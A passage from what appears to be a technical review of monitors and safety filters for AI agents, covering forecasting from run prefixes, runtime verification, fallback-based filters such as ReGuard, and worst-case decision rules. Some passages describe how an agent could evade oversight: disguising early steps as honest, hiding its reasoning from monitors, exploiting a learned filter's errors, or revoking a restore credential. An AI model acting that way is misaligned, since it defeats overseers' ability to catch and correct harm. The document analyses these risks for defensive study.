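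GPT-5-mini sorted the reasoning behind the misses into types of error. Most often, the models accepted a step because it followed a formal procedure, or they examined each step separately and overlooked the pattern.

Some of the gap between people and models may have arisen because the models treated the task as detecting harm rather than forecasting it. The prompt told them to give the highest score if they were certain that "the agent has done something unacceptable", but the researchers had removed everything unacceptable from the prefixes. Guard models are also trained to classify the text they are given.

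The human score is also somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded annotators with an F1 below 0.3. Agreement among the remaining annotators was only moderate. People averaged about 0.83 on complete plans, where the harm is visible, and scored higher on the prefixes. The tables don't make clear whether the two figures use the same measure.

An honest professor might also introduce a final review. If the honest and harmful prefixes were identical, no monitor could do better than guess, so a high score requires some trace of the hidden objective. The researchers replaced telling phrases such as "presented as" with neutral ones, but the published grading example still includes asking for suggestions "to increase apparent transparency". Models did worse when the individual steps looked more innocent, which suggests that they rely partly on such clues. When the monitors saw only the first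 40 percent of each prefix, Gemma 3 27B dropped from 0.839 to 0.258 and the linear probe from 0.774 to 0.044. GPT-4o improved from 0.613 to 0.789, which the paper does not explain.

### When the agent, the task or the goal changes

Agent monitors that learn from past runs forecast what earlier agents would have done next. Suppose 1,000 runs of the database agent began by exporting the records, counting the rows and opening a connection, and 10 of them ended in lost data. After these three steps, the monitor forecasts a 1 percent risk of data loss. The company then installs a new version that begins in the same way but loses data in 20 percent of its runs. The monitor still forecasts 1 percent because the first steps are the same. More runs of the old version would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for the new version.

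Guarantees about the monitor don't cover this case. Wang and colleagues note that their guarantee limits the error from having too few runs, but not the error from a state description that omits something important. The threshold in *PrefixGuard* limits false alarms only if future successful runs resemble the earlier ones. Even without a deliberate change, the false-alarm rate on τ²-Bench was between 10.8 and 13.1 percent, above the intended 10 percent.

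Two studies suggest that forecasts lose more accuracy on a new kind of task than on a new model. Gill and colleagues trained Precog-RM on runs by one model and tested it on runs by others, on new tasks from the same benchmark. It ranked a random successful run above a random failed one about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent when the training data included runs by the tested model. Adding a second model's runs to the training data raised the 80 percent to 84. But on benchmarks it had not trained on, it did no better than an untrained network. Dhodapkar and Pishori found similar rates of violation for two Claude models on the same tasks, though they had only 19 runs of the second model. Huang and colleagues did not test unseen tasks or agents.

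Combining different kinds of tasks in one forecast can make a milder risk level appear more dangerous than a more severe one. In the combined chain from *SafetyDrift*, the mild level has a 46.3 percent chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5 percent for the critical level, because mild states occur mostly in communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. Within each kind of task, a higher level does mean a higher risk. If a company starts using its agent for different work, the mix of tasks changes and the combined forecast becomes wrong, even though the agent behaves as before within each kind of task.

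A changed goal is harder to notice than a changed task. An agent that wants to avoid an alarm has a reason to make its first steps look like those of an honest agent, and a monitor that forecasts from past runs of honest agents will then predict little harm. The agent's written reasoning might still reveal the plan, but this evidence is becoming weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than older ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions.

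Gill and colleagues found that their forecasts did not improve when they used an agent's reasoning as well as its actions and the environment's responses. But they tested this with one model on customer-service tasks, where the agent had nothing to hide and its actions already reflected its reasoning. The result is weak evidence about agents that deliberately begin with ordinary actions.

### Stopped runs have no ending

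A monitor's interventions distort the new runs that would be used to update its outdated forecasts. Suppose the company's monitor stops every run in which the database agent skips the row count, which happens in 100 of 1,000 runs. If the monitor had let those 100 continue, 40 would have lost data, but nobody can observe this. The next monitor's estimate of the risk depends on how the company records the stopped runs.

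| Record for the 100 stopped runs | Estimated risk after skipping the count (true risk 40%) |
|---|---|
| Left out | no data |
| "Harmless", because nothing was lost | 0% |
| "Harmful", because the monitor raised an alarm | 100% |
| The old monitor's prediction | whatever it predicted before |
| A random quarter finish on a practice copy | about 40%, give or take 10 points |

Labeling the runs that a monitor stopped as harmless is the most dangerous choice, because it trains the next version to miss the risks the monitor caught. Leaving those runs out can have a similar effect, since a model without data on a pattern may predict the overall rate of harm, which is low among the remaining runs. Labeling the stopped runs as harmful makes false alarms permanent, because each one is recorded as a confirmed case.

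The training experiment with Precog-RM uses the fourth choice when it rewards a stopped run with its predicted outcome. Some of its settings also use the last choice, forcing 4 of every 16 runs to finish so that at least a quarter of the rewards are real. At θ = 0.7, this made no clear difference to the trained model, which solved 32.2 percent of the test tasks with forced runs and 32.8 percent without. This result doesn't test the distortion in the table, because the researchers trained the monitor's network beforehand and kept it fixed. Only the examples of success and failure for each task changed during training. Without forced runs, new examples can come only from runs the monitor was unsure about, which may not be typical.

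Letting a suspicious run finish in a simulator only uses computation, but letting it finish on real customer records could cause the harm that the monitor is meant to prevent. The company can let such runs continue on a practice copy, but the copy has to be realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would on the real system.

Redirecting an agent also hides what it would have done otherwise. If the monitor in *ProbGuard* warns the household robot and the run ends safely, we can't tell from the log whether the robot would have turned off the stove without the warning. The run is evidence about robots that are warned, so a forecast that counts it as an ordinary safe run will underestimate the danger when there is no warning. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting all their runs before the monitor goes into use and never updating the data, but the data go out of date as soon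 as the agent changes.

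## Worst-case continuations and safety filters with a fallback

Forecasts based on past runs can become wrong when the agent changes, but a few conclusions about a prefix hold for any agent because they are true of every possible continuation.

### What a prefix can prove

Suppose the company gives its database agent one rule: never delete the old records before someone has checked the new copy. At any moment, the log is one of the following:

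- A bad prefix, which breaks the rule in every continuation. The agent has deleted the old records and nobody had checked the copy. Nothing that happens later can undo the violation.
- A good prefix, which breaks the rule in no continuation. Someone has checked the copy while the old records still existed, so the agent may now delete them or keep them.
- An undecided prefix, which can still go either way. The old records exist and nobody has checked the copy yet.

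Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, build monitors from these categories and credit good and bad prefixes to earlier work by Kupferman and Vardi. Runtime verification means checking a running program against a formal rule. Their monitor outputs "true" for a good prefix, "false" for a bad one and "inconclusive" for the rest. The third output avoids labeling an undecided prefix true or false, which would mislead users. One of their example rules, that nothing bad may happen until a program has called its initialization function, has the same form as the database rule. The method automatically translates such a rule into a small state machine that reads the log one event at a time and outputs "true" or "false" at the first event that determines the result.

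If the reward is 1 for obeying the rule and 0 for breaking it, a bad prefix has a V_best of 0, a good prefix has a V_worst of 1, and an undecided prefix has a V_best of 1 and a V_worst of 0. Neither value depends on probabilities, so a verdict of "true" or "false" remains correct for a new version of the agent. The disadvantage is that "inconclusive" covers both a careful agent and one that is about to type the deletion command. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, uses four verdicts instead, dividing the undecided prefixes into those that will possibly violate the rule and those that will possibly conform to it.

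### Safety and liveness

Some rules have no bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider (1985) explain why in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a finished program repeats its last state forever.

A safety property, such as the deletion rule, requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation could repair the damage. A liveness property, such as "the agent eventually moves all the records", requires that something good eventually happens. Every prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies it. Even a year without progress doesn't violate the record-moving property, because the agent could still finish later.

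A monitor can confirm that the agent has moved all the records, but it can never report that the agent has failed to move them. For the rule "the agent eventually retries every failed copy", it can't report either result, because another copy could always fail later. Adding a deadline solves the problem. "The agent moves all the records by 6 a.m. on Monday" is a safety property, and a log that reaches 6 a.m. with records missing is a bad prefix.

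Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For any rule, take these two conditions:

1. The run contains no bad prefix.
2. The run either obeys the rule or contains a bad prefix.

A run that meets both conditions obeys the rule. Condition 1 is a safety property by construction. Condition 2 is a liveness property because a prefix that isn't bad has a continuation that obeys the rule, and a bad prefix already meets the condition.

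Stopping an agent lets a monitor enforce only the safety half of a rule. If the monitor stops the agent before its first command, the agent will never break the deletion rule, but it will never move a record either.

### Why literal pessimism stops everything

V_worst is 0 whenever some continuation breaks the rule. This is the case even before the agent has done anything, because the agent has permission to delete records and its next command could be a deletion at any point until someone checks the copy. If a cautious company stopped the agent whenever V_worst is 0, the monitor would raise an alarm at every step, and the alarms wouldn't show which steps increased the danger.

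The problem gets worse as agents become more capable. Each new tool adds possible continuations and removes none, so V_worst can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. An agent that can only read the database passes the test for the deletion rule, while an agent that is useful for a migration fails it from the start. (BRT-ALIGN, the text monitor described earlier, avoids this only because its "worst case" considers a single continuation.)

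Waiting for a bad prefix is the opposite extreme. A monitor that checks each command before it runs can block the deletion itself, which is enough when one command causes the whole violation. But if the harm has already become unavoidable by then, the monitor intervenes too late.

### Ways to limit the worst case

Suppose that from a certain prefix, the database job ends at 5 with probability 0.94, at −1 after a day of downtime with probability 0.05, and at −100 with lost records with probability 0.01.

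| Score for the prefix | Value |
|---|---|
| V_own, the plain average | 3.65 |
| Worst ending with a probability of at least 2% | −1 |
| Average of the worst 10% | −8.5 |
| Average of the worst 5% | −20.8 |
| Average of the worst 1% | −100 |
| V_worst | −100 |

A probability floor excludes endings below a set probability. It is simple, but its effect depends on how the evaluator groups the endings. If the agent can lose the records in five ways, each with a probability of 0.5 percent, a floor of 1 percent excludes all five, even though the total risk is 2.5 percent. A floor on exact texts is useless because even a 200-token text whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of less than one in a billion. The floor also doesn't account for severity. With a floor of 2 percent, the score in the table would be the same even if the worst ending had a value of −100,000.

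Averaging the worst few percent, usually called conditional value at risk (CVaR), avoids these problems. In the example, the worst 5 percent is the 1 percent with lost records and 4 of the 5 percent with downtime, so the score is (1 × (−100) + 4 × (−1)) / 5 = −20.8. Unlike the exponential formula V_λ, CVaR ranks prefixes the same way if the company multiplies all its scores by ten.

The worst of K rollouts looks similar, but its meaning changes with the amount of computation. For the same prefix, the average lowest result is:

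| Rollouts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lowest result | 3.65 | −7.2 | −63.8 | −100 |

With a threshold of −10, the company would on average allow the job after ten rollouts and stop it after 100, although the job is the same. The all-of-K score for pass-or-fail tasks also falls as the number of rollouts grows. CVaR averages the worst fixed percentage of rollouts, so adding rollouts makes it more accurate without making it more pessimistic. But it still needs a large sample. The worst 5 percent of 20 rollouts is one rollout, and 82 percent of samples that size would contain no case of lost records.

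A short horizon also reduces pessimism, because an agent can do only a limited amount in its next three commands. But harm may already be unavoidable by the time it comes within the horizon.

### Testing a limited set of continuations

The last option is to take the true worst case over a set of plausible continuations, but choosing the set is difficult. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) studies this problem in robots that plan using a learned model of what will happen after each action. The set contains outcomes that are close to the model's prediction and resemble situations in the model's training data. Seo and Bajcsy used held-out recordings to choose how far an outcome may be from the prediction, aiming to cover every step in 99 percent of similar runs.

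The researchers first tested the method on a simulated toy car that random forces push sideways. For this car, they could calculate exactly which states were unsafe. Each row below represents a monitor with a different assumption about the next state.

| Assumed next state | Safe states marked unsafe | Unsafe states marked safe | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0% | 33.7% | 21.8% |
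| Average of the worst 5% | 2.8% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Worst of 10 samples | 16.2% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Worst in the calibrated set | 2.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Worst in a set with half the allowed distance | 0.1% | 27.1% | – |
| Worst in a set with twice the allowed distance | 73.3% | 0.7% | – |

Worst of 10 is so cautious partly because the monitor applies it at every step of the forecast. If bad luck has a 10 percent chance at each step, ten samples include it 65 percent of the time, so the forecast includes bad luck at most steps instead of one in ten. The last two rows show that the method is sensitive to the allowed distance, since doubling it made the monitor reject almost three quarters of the safe states.

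In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid onto a third. The robot didn't know the sliding block's weight or friction. Without a filter, one control policy succeeded in 44 percent of runs and dropped the block in 54 percent. With the calibrated set, it succeeded in 73 percent and failed in 19 percent. Without the requirement that outcomes resemble the training data, the success rate fell to zero and the arm still dropped the block in 43 percent of runs. This more pessimistic version probably did worse than the calibrated one because it was guarding against events that could not happen. On a real robot that served fried eggs, the calibrated filter reduced failures from 44 to 13 percent.

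### Safety filters

These experiments limit how unlucky the robot can be, but they don't assume that it will make bad choices. Control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as cars and aircraft, uses this combination in a device called a safety filter. It has three parts:

- The fallback policy is a trusted behavior that tries only to avoid failure.
- The monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still avoid failure after the next proposed action.
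- The intervention rule lets the action through if the answer is yes and otherwise runs the fallback policy.

The monitor uses this value:

V(s) = max over the controller's actions, min over disturbances, of the smallest future safety margin

Here s is the current state, the facts about the system that determine what can happen next. The safety margin measures the distance from failure, such as the number of meters to an obstacle, and is negative once the system has failed. Disturbances are everything the controller doesn't choose, such as wind, an icy road or errors in the model. The controller and the disturbances take turns, so the value can be worked out one step at a time:

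V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

This is the same alternation of maxima and minima that a chess program uses, with nature in place of the opponent. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to compute it for moving systems.

If V(s) is zero or more, the controller can avoid failure forever, even in the worst case. The set of states from which failure is still avoidable is known as the viability kernel. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a state outside it may look fine because nothing has failed yet. Such a state is a bad prefix if we count only the continuations that the system can physically produce.

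Taking the smallest margin differs from adding up rewards, because in a sum a profitable hour could outweigh a crash. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in systems without randomness, a large enough penalty for failure also makes the best policy avoid failure wherever it can. In theory, a larger penalty than necessary does no harm. But the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to calculate, and very large penalties can make a policy harder to train.

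### A braking car

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) and can only brake, not steer. On a dry road it slows by 8 m/s every second, and on a wet one by 5 m/s. The car has no way of knowing which kind of road it is on. The distance it needs to stop is v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b is its braking rate. That is 25 meters on the dry road and 40 meters on the wet one. The worst disturbance is the wet road, so

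V = distance to the wall − v²/10

| Distance to the wall | Speed | Worst stopping distance | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 25 m |
| 45 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 5 m |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | −10 m |
| 30 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |

In the third row, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash on a wet road. On a dry road, the car would stop 5 meters short of the wall.

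A filter could check the driver's proposed action once per second, with full braking as its fallback policy. At 65 meters, the driver wants to speed up by 2 m/s over the next second. This would leave the car 44 meters from the wall at 22 m/s, with a stopping distance of 48.4 meters. V would be −4.4, so the filter would brake instead. If the driver only wants to hold the speed, the car will be at 45 meters with a V of 5, so the filter allows it. Holding the speed for another second would leave 25 meters when the car may need 40 to stop, so the filter brakes. The car stops 5 meters from the wall on a wet road and 20 meters from it on a dry one.

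Other assumptions give worse results. Under literal pessimism, the monitor would raise an alarm about a car parked 10 meters from the wall, since someone could drive it into the wall. A monitor that projects only one second ahead at the current speed would not raise an alarm until the wall was 20 meters away. On a wet road, the car would then hit the wall at 14 m/s even with full braking.

The filter needs to simulate only one second of driving and at most a few seconds of braking, but its conclusion holds indefinitely, because a stopped car stays safe as long as the brakes stay on. A short horizon is therefore enough if the fallback policy ends in a state it can keep safe.

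### Why the best case is justified here

V(s) takes a maximum over the controller's actions, which optimistically assumes that the controller will choose the best ones. The same assumption made the rule about restorable records so weak, because nothing forced the agent to restore them. It is justified in a safety filter because the filter can impose the fallback policy, so the car brakes even if the driver doesn't. If the filter could only flash warnings and the driver ignored half of them, the same calculation would still let the car drive to 45 meters, and it would then often crash.

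The monitor should base its predictions on its own fallback policy rather than the best possible controller. If the automatic brakes slow the car by only 3 m/s every second, the car needs 67 meters to stop. A monitor that assumes 5 m/s every second would allow states from which these brakes can't stop the car in time. For a fixed fallback policy, the maximum disappears from the formula and V becomes the fallback's own-policy value under the worst disturbances. The fallback is then the completer, and it actually takes control, unlike the completers used to label steps in mathematics.

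The protection also doesn't depend on predicting what the driver will do. If the car starts in a recoverable state and the filter allows only actions that lead to recoverable states, the car never leaves them, even with a reckless or hostile driver. A grammar mask provides the same kind of guarantee for the format of a text.

The simplest filter does nothing until the last moment and then intervenes with full force. Borquez and colleagues note that this sudden switching makes real machines move jerkily, and they develop smoother filters that mix the two controllers.

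The best-case value has a less obvious weakness when a rule requires the agent to achieve something. Sharpless and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* with a system that has two states, 0 and 1. The agent can choose either state at every step, and it has to reach 1 eventually. Staying at 0 gets the highest possible score, because the agent could still move to 1 at the next step. A policy that always takes an action with the highest score may therefore stay at 0 forever. To prevent this, they find the shortest deadline that still allows the best score and use a timer to hold the policy to it. In their drone tests, a filter for safety alone kept the drone safe but left its task incomplete, while a filter for the whole rule kept the drone safe and ensured it finished the task.

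### From refusal to recovery

A chatbot can usually refuse a dangerous request without causing harm, but an agent that stops responding while steering a car may cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore built ReGuard, a safety filter for AI agents. ReGuard is a language model with 1 billion parameters that reads a text description of the situation and scores each possible action by the smallest future safety margin it expects. It uses these scores both to monitor the agent and to choose a fallback action. If the agent's proposed action scores above zero, it goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the fallback.

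ReGuard learned these scores by reinforcement learning in simulators, so it trained on what happened many steps later, not on whether an action's wording looked dangerous. However, its value function averages over the environment's responses instead of taking the minimum over disturbances, and the car's movements in the driving test are deterministic.

In that test, an agent steers a car past two round obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead. To judge ReGuard as a fallback policy, the researchers first let it drive the whole time.

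| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with access to the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on single actions, labels from the policy above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single actions, labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two versions trained on single actions differ only in the quality of their labels, so comparing them shows how much a correct forecast of later steps matters. ReGuard's training for this task also rewarded reaching the goal, so its success rate reflects more than safety. The general-purpose models had no training for the task, and newer models would probably do better. As a monitor, GPT-5 came close to literal pessimism, approving only 2 percent of the actions from which its own steering could have recovered.

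ReGuard had the opposite problem. It approved 99 percent of the actions from which it could recover, but also 44 percent of those from which it couldn't. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover. One possible cause is that taking the maximum of inexact scores tends to give too high a value, although the training method includes a standard correction for this.

The researchers then used ReGuard to protect Llama agents of several sizes, without retraining it for each one. The agents reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with any other filter tested. One of the other filters was a monitor modeled on LlamaGuard, a classifier that blocks unsafe outputs. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it raised an alarm, which isn't an option in a moving car. Agents with this monitor reached the goal no more often than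 agents with no filter.

Adding a good fallback policy, one that had reached the goal 81.9 percent of the time when driving alone, didn't help this monitor much. The monitor had learned to recognize only actions that cause a crash at the next step, so when it raised an alarm, it was often too late to steer away. A monitor and a fallback policy have to match, because the more slowly the fallback recovers, the earlier the monitor needs to act.

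The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items before checkout and had to bring the cart below $50. If it uses up its removals on cheap items, failure becomes unavoidable before checkout, just as it does for a car too close to the wall. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, only two or three more than the smaller Llama models.

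In a third task, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. The advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, with ReGuard intervening at 62 percent of the steps. With a second simulated driver, which listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. But the researchers told ReGuard the correct action each time, so this task tested its ability to persuade the driver, not its ability to find a safe action. ReGuard couldn't impose the correct action, and 57.1 percent of the runs with the second driver still failed.

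### Weak fallbacks and early switching

A filter can also reject many safe states. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared three filters for robots and cars that use a ready-made fallback policy, which engineers call a backup:

- Model predictive shielding simulates the normal controller for one short interval and the backup after that. It allows the normal controller only if this whole path is safe and ends in a place where the backup can remain safe.
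- A backup control barrier function adjusts each command as little as possible so that the robot stays in states from which the backup works immediately.
- Gatekeeper simulates many paths, each switching to the backup at a different time, and allows the normal controller to continue if any of them is safe.

In one simulation, a robot has to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup maneuver is to drive into a small alcove and wait. With the two stricter filters, which require an almost immediate retreat, the robot returned to the alcove whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once, then left as soon as it could safely continue and still be able to retreat later. In a highway simulation, the car's own lane was clear,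 but the backup maneuver was to change lanes past a moving vehicle. The two stricter filters caused unnecessary lane changes.

| Filter | Hallway: time under normal control | Reached the goal | Highway: time under normal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

The figures are averages over five trials. Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper allows the normal controller in every state where model predictive shielding does, because the paths it checks include the one that model predictive shielding checks. Checking the paths in parallel took gatekeeper about the same time, 1.3 milliseconds per decision in the hallway.

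A database migration can have the same structure. A rollback may be impossible halfway through a switch-over but work again two minutes later. A filter that requires a rollback to be possible after every command would never allow the switch-over. A filter that accepts a later rollback could allow it, but only by predicting what the agent will do in those two minutes. The robots' normal controllers were known programs, so the filter could calculate their next moves. But a language agent samples its actions, and a single unexpected command would invalidate the check. The company could avoid this by having the agent submit the entire switch-over as a fixed script, which the filter would check and then run unchanged.

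No switching time can make up for a weak fallback. If the brakes need 67 meters to stop the car instead of 40, the filter has to intervene 27 meters earlier, even though better brakes could still have stopped the car in time. One remedy is to have several fallbacks. *Policy Library CBF*, a 2026 paper by Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, simulates a library of them in parallel and treats a state as safe for the next few seconds if at least one keeps the margin positive. On an icy road, steering into an empty lane may work when braking doesn't. These fallbacks are much easier to write because they don't have to end in a permanently safe state, but the check alone proves nothing about what happens after those few seconds.

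### Where the approach strains for language agents

A short equation describes how a car brakes, but nobody has one for a customer's reply, a colleague's reaction to an email or the behavior of an old server. Pandya and colleagues needed a simulator that reports reliable outcomes for each task, and they acknowledge that many kinds of agent work don't have one. Seo and Bajcsy instead learned the dynamics from recordings and calibrated a set of plausible outcomes. Their coverage guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, and a new agent may quickly reach situations that no recording contains.

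An agent's log is also an incomplete description of the state. Two databases can have identical logs even though one has a damaged backup. A cautious filter has to treat both as unrecoverable until someone tests the backup. Seo and Bajcsy found that their method helps with hidden information as well as random events. When they kept the physics of the block task fixed, so that the main uncertainty was what the cameras couldn't show, their method succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for an ordinary filter.

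Learned values are less reliable than calculated ones. A filter with exact values can guarantee safety for any agent within the limits of its model, but ReGuard has no such guarantee. Its errors matter most near the point of no return, because if it approves the wrong action there, the fallback can no longer prevent a failure. An agent may even steer toward these errors if they let it finish its task faster.

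What counts as a failure is often unclear too. With a $50 budget, it's easy to calculate how far a shopping cart is from the limit, but a rule like "don't mislead the customer" offers no obvious way to measure how close a conversation is to failure. Pandya and colleagues suggest that written rules, models that act as judges, or simulations of later consequences could define failure in such cases. ReGuard itself learns one fixed definition, so it can't adapt to a different user's requirements when it runs.

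Finally, many actions have no safe fallback. No fallback policy can recall an email that a stranger has read, so the filter has to evaluate the email before the agent sends it. Even stopping can cause harm if it leaves half the customers in one database and half in another. The company can make more states recoverable by taking snapshots, delaying outgoing messages and testing its restore procedure. It also has to count the loss of the fallback as a failure. Otherwise, the agent could revoke the password that the restore procedure uses, and the filter might classify every later state as recoverable when none is.

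## Which assumption suits a safety decision

A safety filter can assume the best about its fallback policy because it can make the fallback take over. The person or program overseeing an agent partway through a task usually controls only part of what happens next. This overseer can let the agent take its next step, stop it, hand the task to a fallback policy or ask a person. Each choice leads to a different continuation, so the overseer needs a forecast for each.

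### A task worth 10 and a harm that costs 1,000

Suppose that finishing the database migration is worth 10 points to the company, losing customer records costs 1,000, and stopping now is worth 0. In past runs, the agent finished safely 98 percent of the time and lost records the other 2 percent. If nobody steps in later, the own-policy value of continuing is

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2

and the company should stop the agent. Now suppose the company compares the two databases every night, and this check catches and undoes 90 percent of the losses. A run with an undone loss is worth 0, and only 0.2 percent of runs end in lasting harm:

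0.98 × 10 − 0.002 × 1,000 = 7.8

The company should now let the agent continue.

V_best is 10 with or without the check, so a best-case rule lets the agent continue either way. Because the check can miss a loss, V_worst stays at −1,000 even with the check, and a worst-case rule stops the agent in both cases. Neither rule depends on whether the check is in place, which is the one fact that decides whether continuing is worthwhile. A company that looked only at V_best would see no reason to add the check, although it is worth up to 7.8 points per run.

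### Who controls the rest of the run

The example suggests a rule: for each part of the continuation, the overseer should assume whatever fits the party that controls that part.

| Who controls this part | What to assume |
|---|---|
| The overseer | The best action it can enforce |
| An agent with a well-measured record | Its usual behavior |
| Chance, such as a server crash | The average |
| An opponent, or an agent whose aims are in doubt | The worst it can do within stated limits |

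The argument for the rule is that an optimistic assumption is safe only if someone can make it come true. The overseer can make an assumption about its own later actions come true by taking those actions, but it can't ensure that the agent will choose well. An opponent searches for the worst continuation, so an average over past runs without such a search is too optimistic.

One run can contain all of these parts. The overseer can work backward from the end, as in tree search, and apply the assumption that fits each step. In the example, the company decides whether to run the nightly check, so it may assume the check will run. But it doesn't decide whether the check works, so it has to use the measured 90 percent.

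Control can also shift during a run. If the agent has permission to edit the comparison script, the agent partly controls the check, and the check's 90 percent record comes from runs in which the agent didn't edit the script. An irreversible action also takes control away from the overseer, because nothing the overseer enforces afterward can change the result.

The hardest part of applying the rule is deciding when an agent's aims are in doubt. If a company treated every doubt as proof of hostility, it would have to stop every agent. It can instead estimate the probability, w, that the agent is hostile. If a hostile agent would destroy the records and get past the check, continuing is worth (1 − w) × 7.8 − w × 1,000, which is negative once w is above 0.8 percent, or about 1 in 130. If losing the records counted as a loss of only 100, the company could accept a w of almost 9 percent. So when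 the possible harm is very large, even a small doubt about the agent's aims justifies the worst-case answer.

### Irreversible harm and an uncertain 98 percent

At a 98 percent safety rate, continuing is worthwhile only if the company can undo more than 51 percent of the losses. Some losses may be permanent, for instance if the agent has sent the records to a stranger, but the check still undoes 90 percent of the others.

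| Share of losses that nobody can undo | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | 7.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 | −3.0 |

The answer changes at about 43 percent. The agent is equally reliable in every column.

Uncertainty about the 98 percent matters only if the estimate could be wrong by enough to change the decision. If the true rate is equally likely to be 97 or 99 percent, the expected value of one run is still 7.8, because the value changes linearly with the rate. With the check, the company breaks even at a loss rate of 9.1 percent. One loss in 50 runs gives an estimated loss rate of 2 percent, but the upper 95 percent confidence limit is also 9.1 percent, so the evidence only just supports continuing. Ten losses in 500 runs give the same estimate with an upper limit of about 3.4 percent, at which continuing is still worth 6.3 per run.

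Without the check, the loss rate has to be below 1 percent. The company would need about 300 runs in a row without a loss to show this with 95 percent confidence. Extra trial runs on a practice copy are particularly useful if the company plans to use the agent thousands of times, because it would repeat a wrong decision every time.

### Walking along a cliff

Cliff walking, a standard textbook example in reinforcement learning, shows how the assumption about later steps changes the first ones. A walker crosses a small grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The walker loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. While learning, it makes a random move 10 percent of the time.

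Two learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, learn different routes. Q-learning values a move by its immediate reward plus the value of the best next move, so it assumes perfect play from then on. It learns the shortest route, right along the edge. SARSA instead uses the value of the next move the walker actually makes, including random slips, and learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. During training, Q-learning earns less reward than SARSA because its walker sometimes falls off the edge.

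One random move in four goes toward the cliff, so the chance of a fall along the edge is 2.5 percent per square and 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22 percent, over ten squares.

The table gives an approximate penalty for each of three routes: the number of steps plus 100 times the chance of a fall. In the last column, an opponent controls the same 10 percent of moves and always pushes toward the cliff. The walker steps back after every push.

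| Route | No slips | Random slips | Slips aimed by an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 35 | 78 |
| One row back | 15 | 16 | 25 |
| Top row | 17 | 17 | 18 |

A different route is best in each column. Q-learning's route is correct if the slips end after training, and both methods settle on it if the random moves gradually disappear. It would also be correct with a railing along the cliff, because a slip would then only waste a few steps. The overseer can make sure the railing is there, which justifies the best-case assumption even for a walker that keeps slipping.

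The last column is a bounded worst case. If the opponent controlled every move, no route would be acceptable.

### What someone would do and what they could do

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about whether to judge an act by what the person would do next or by what they could do next. Timmerman and Cohen (2019), in *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, introduce it with Professor Procrastinate, a case that Holly Smith devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986. A student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes it, the student gets no job. She could write the review, but if she agrees, she will put it off and never write it.

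Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. Possibilism judges agreeing by something like V_best, and actualism by something like V_own.

The main objection to possibilism is that a person who follows it can cause the worst outcome. If the student's life depended on the review, possibilists would still say the professor should agree to write it, even though she would not write it. They reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the review, and also a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write it.

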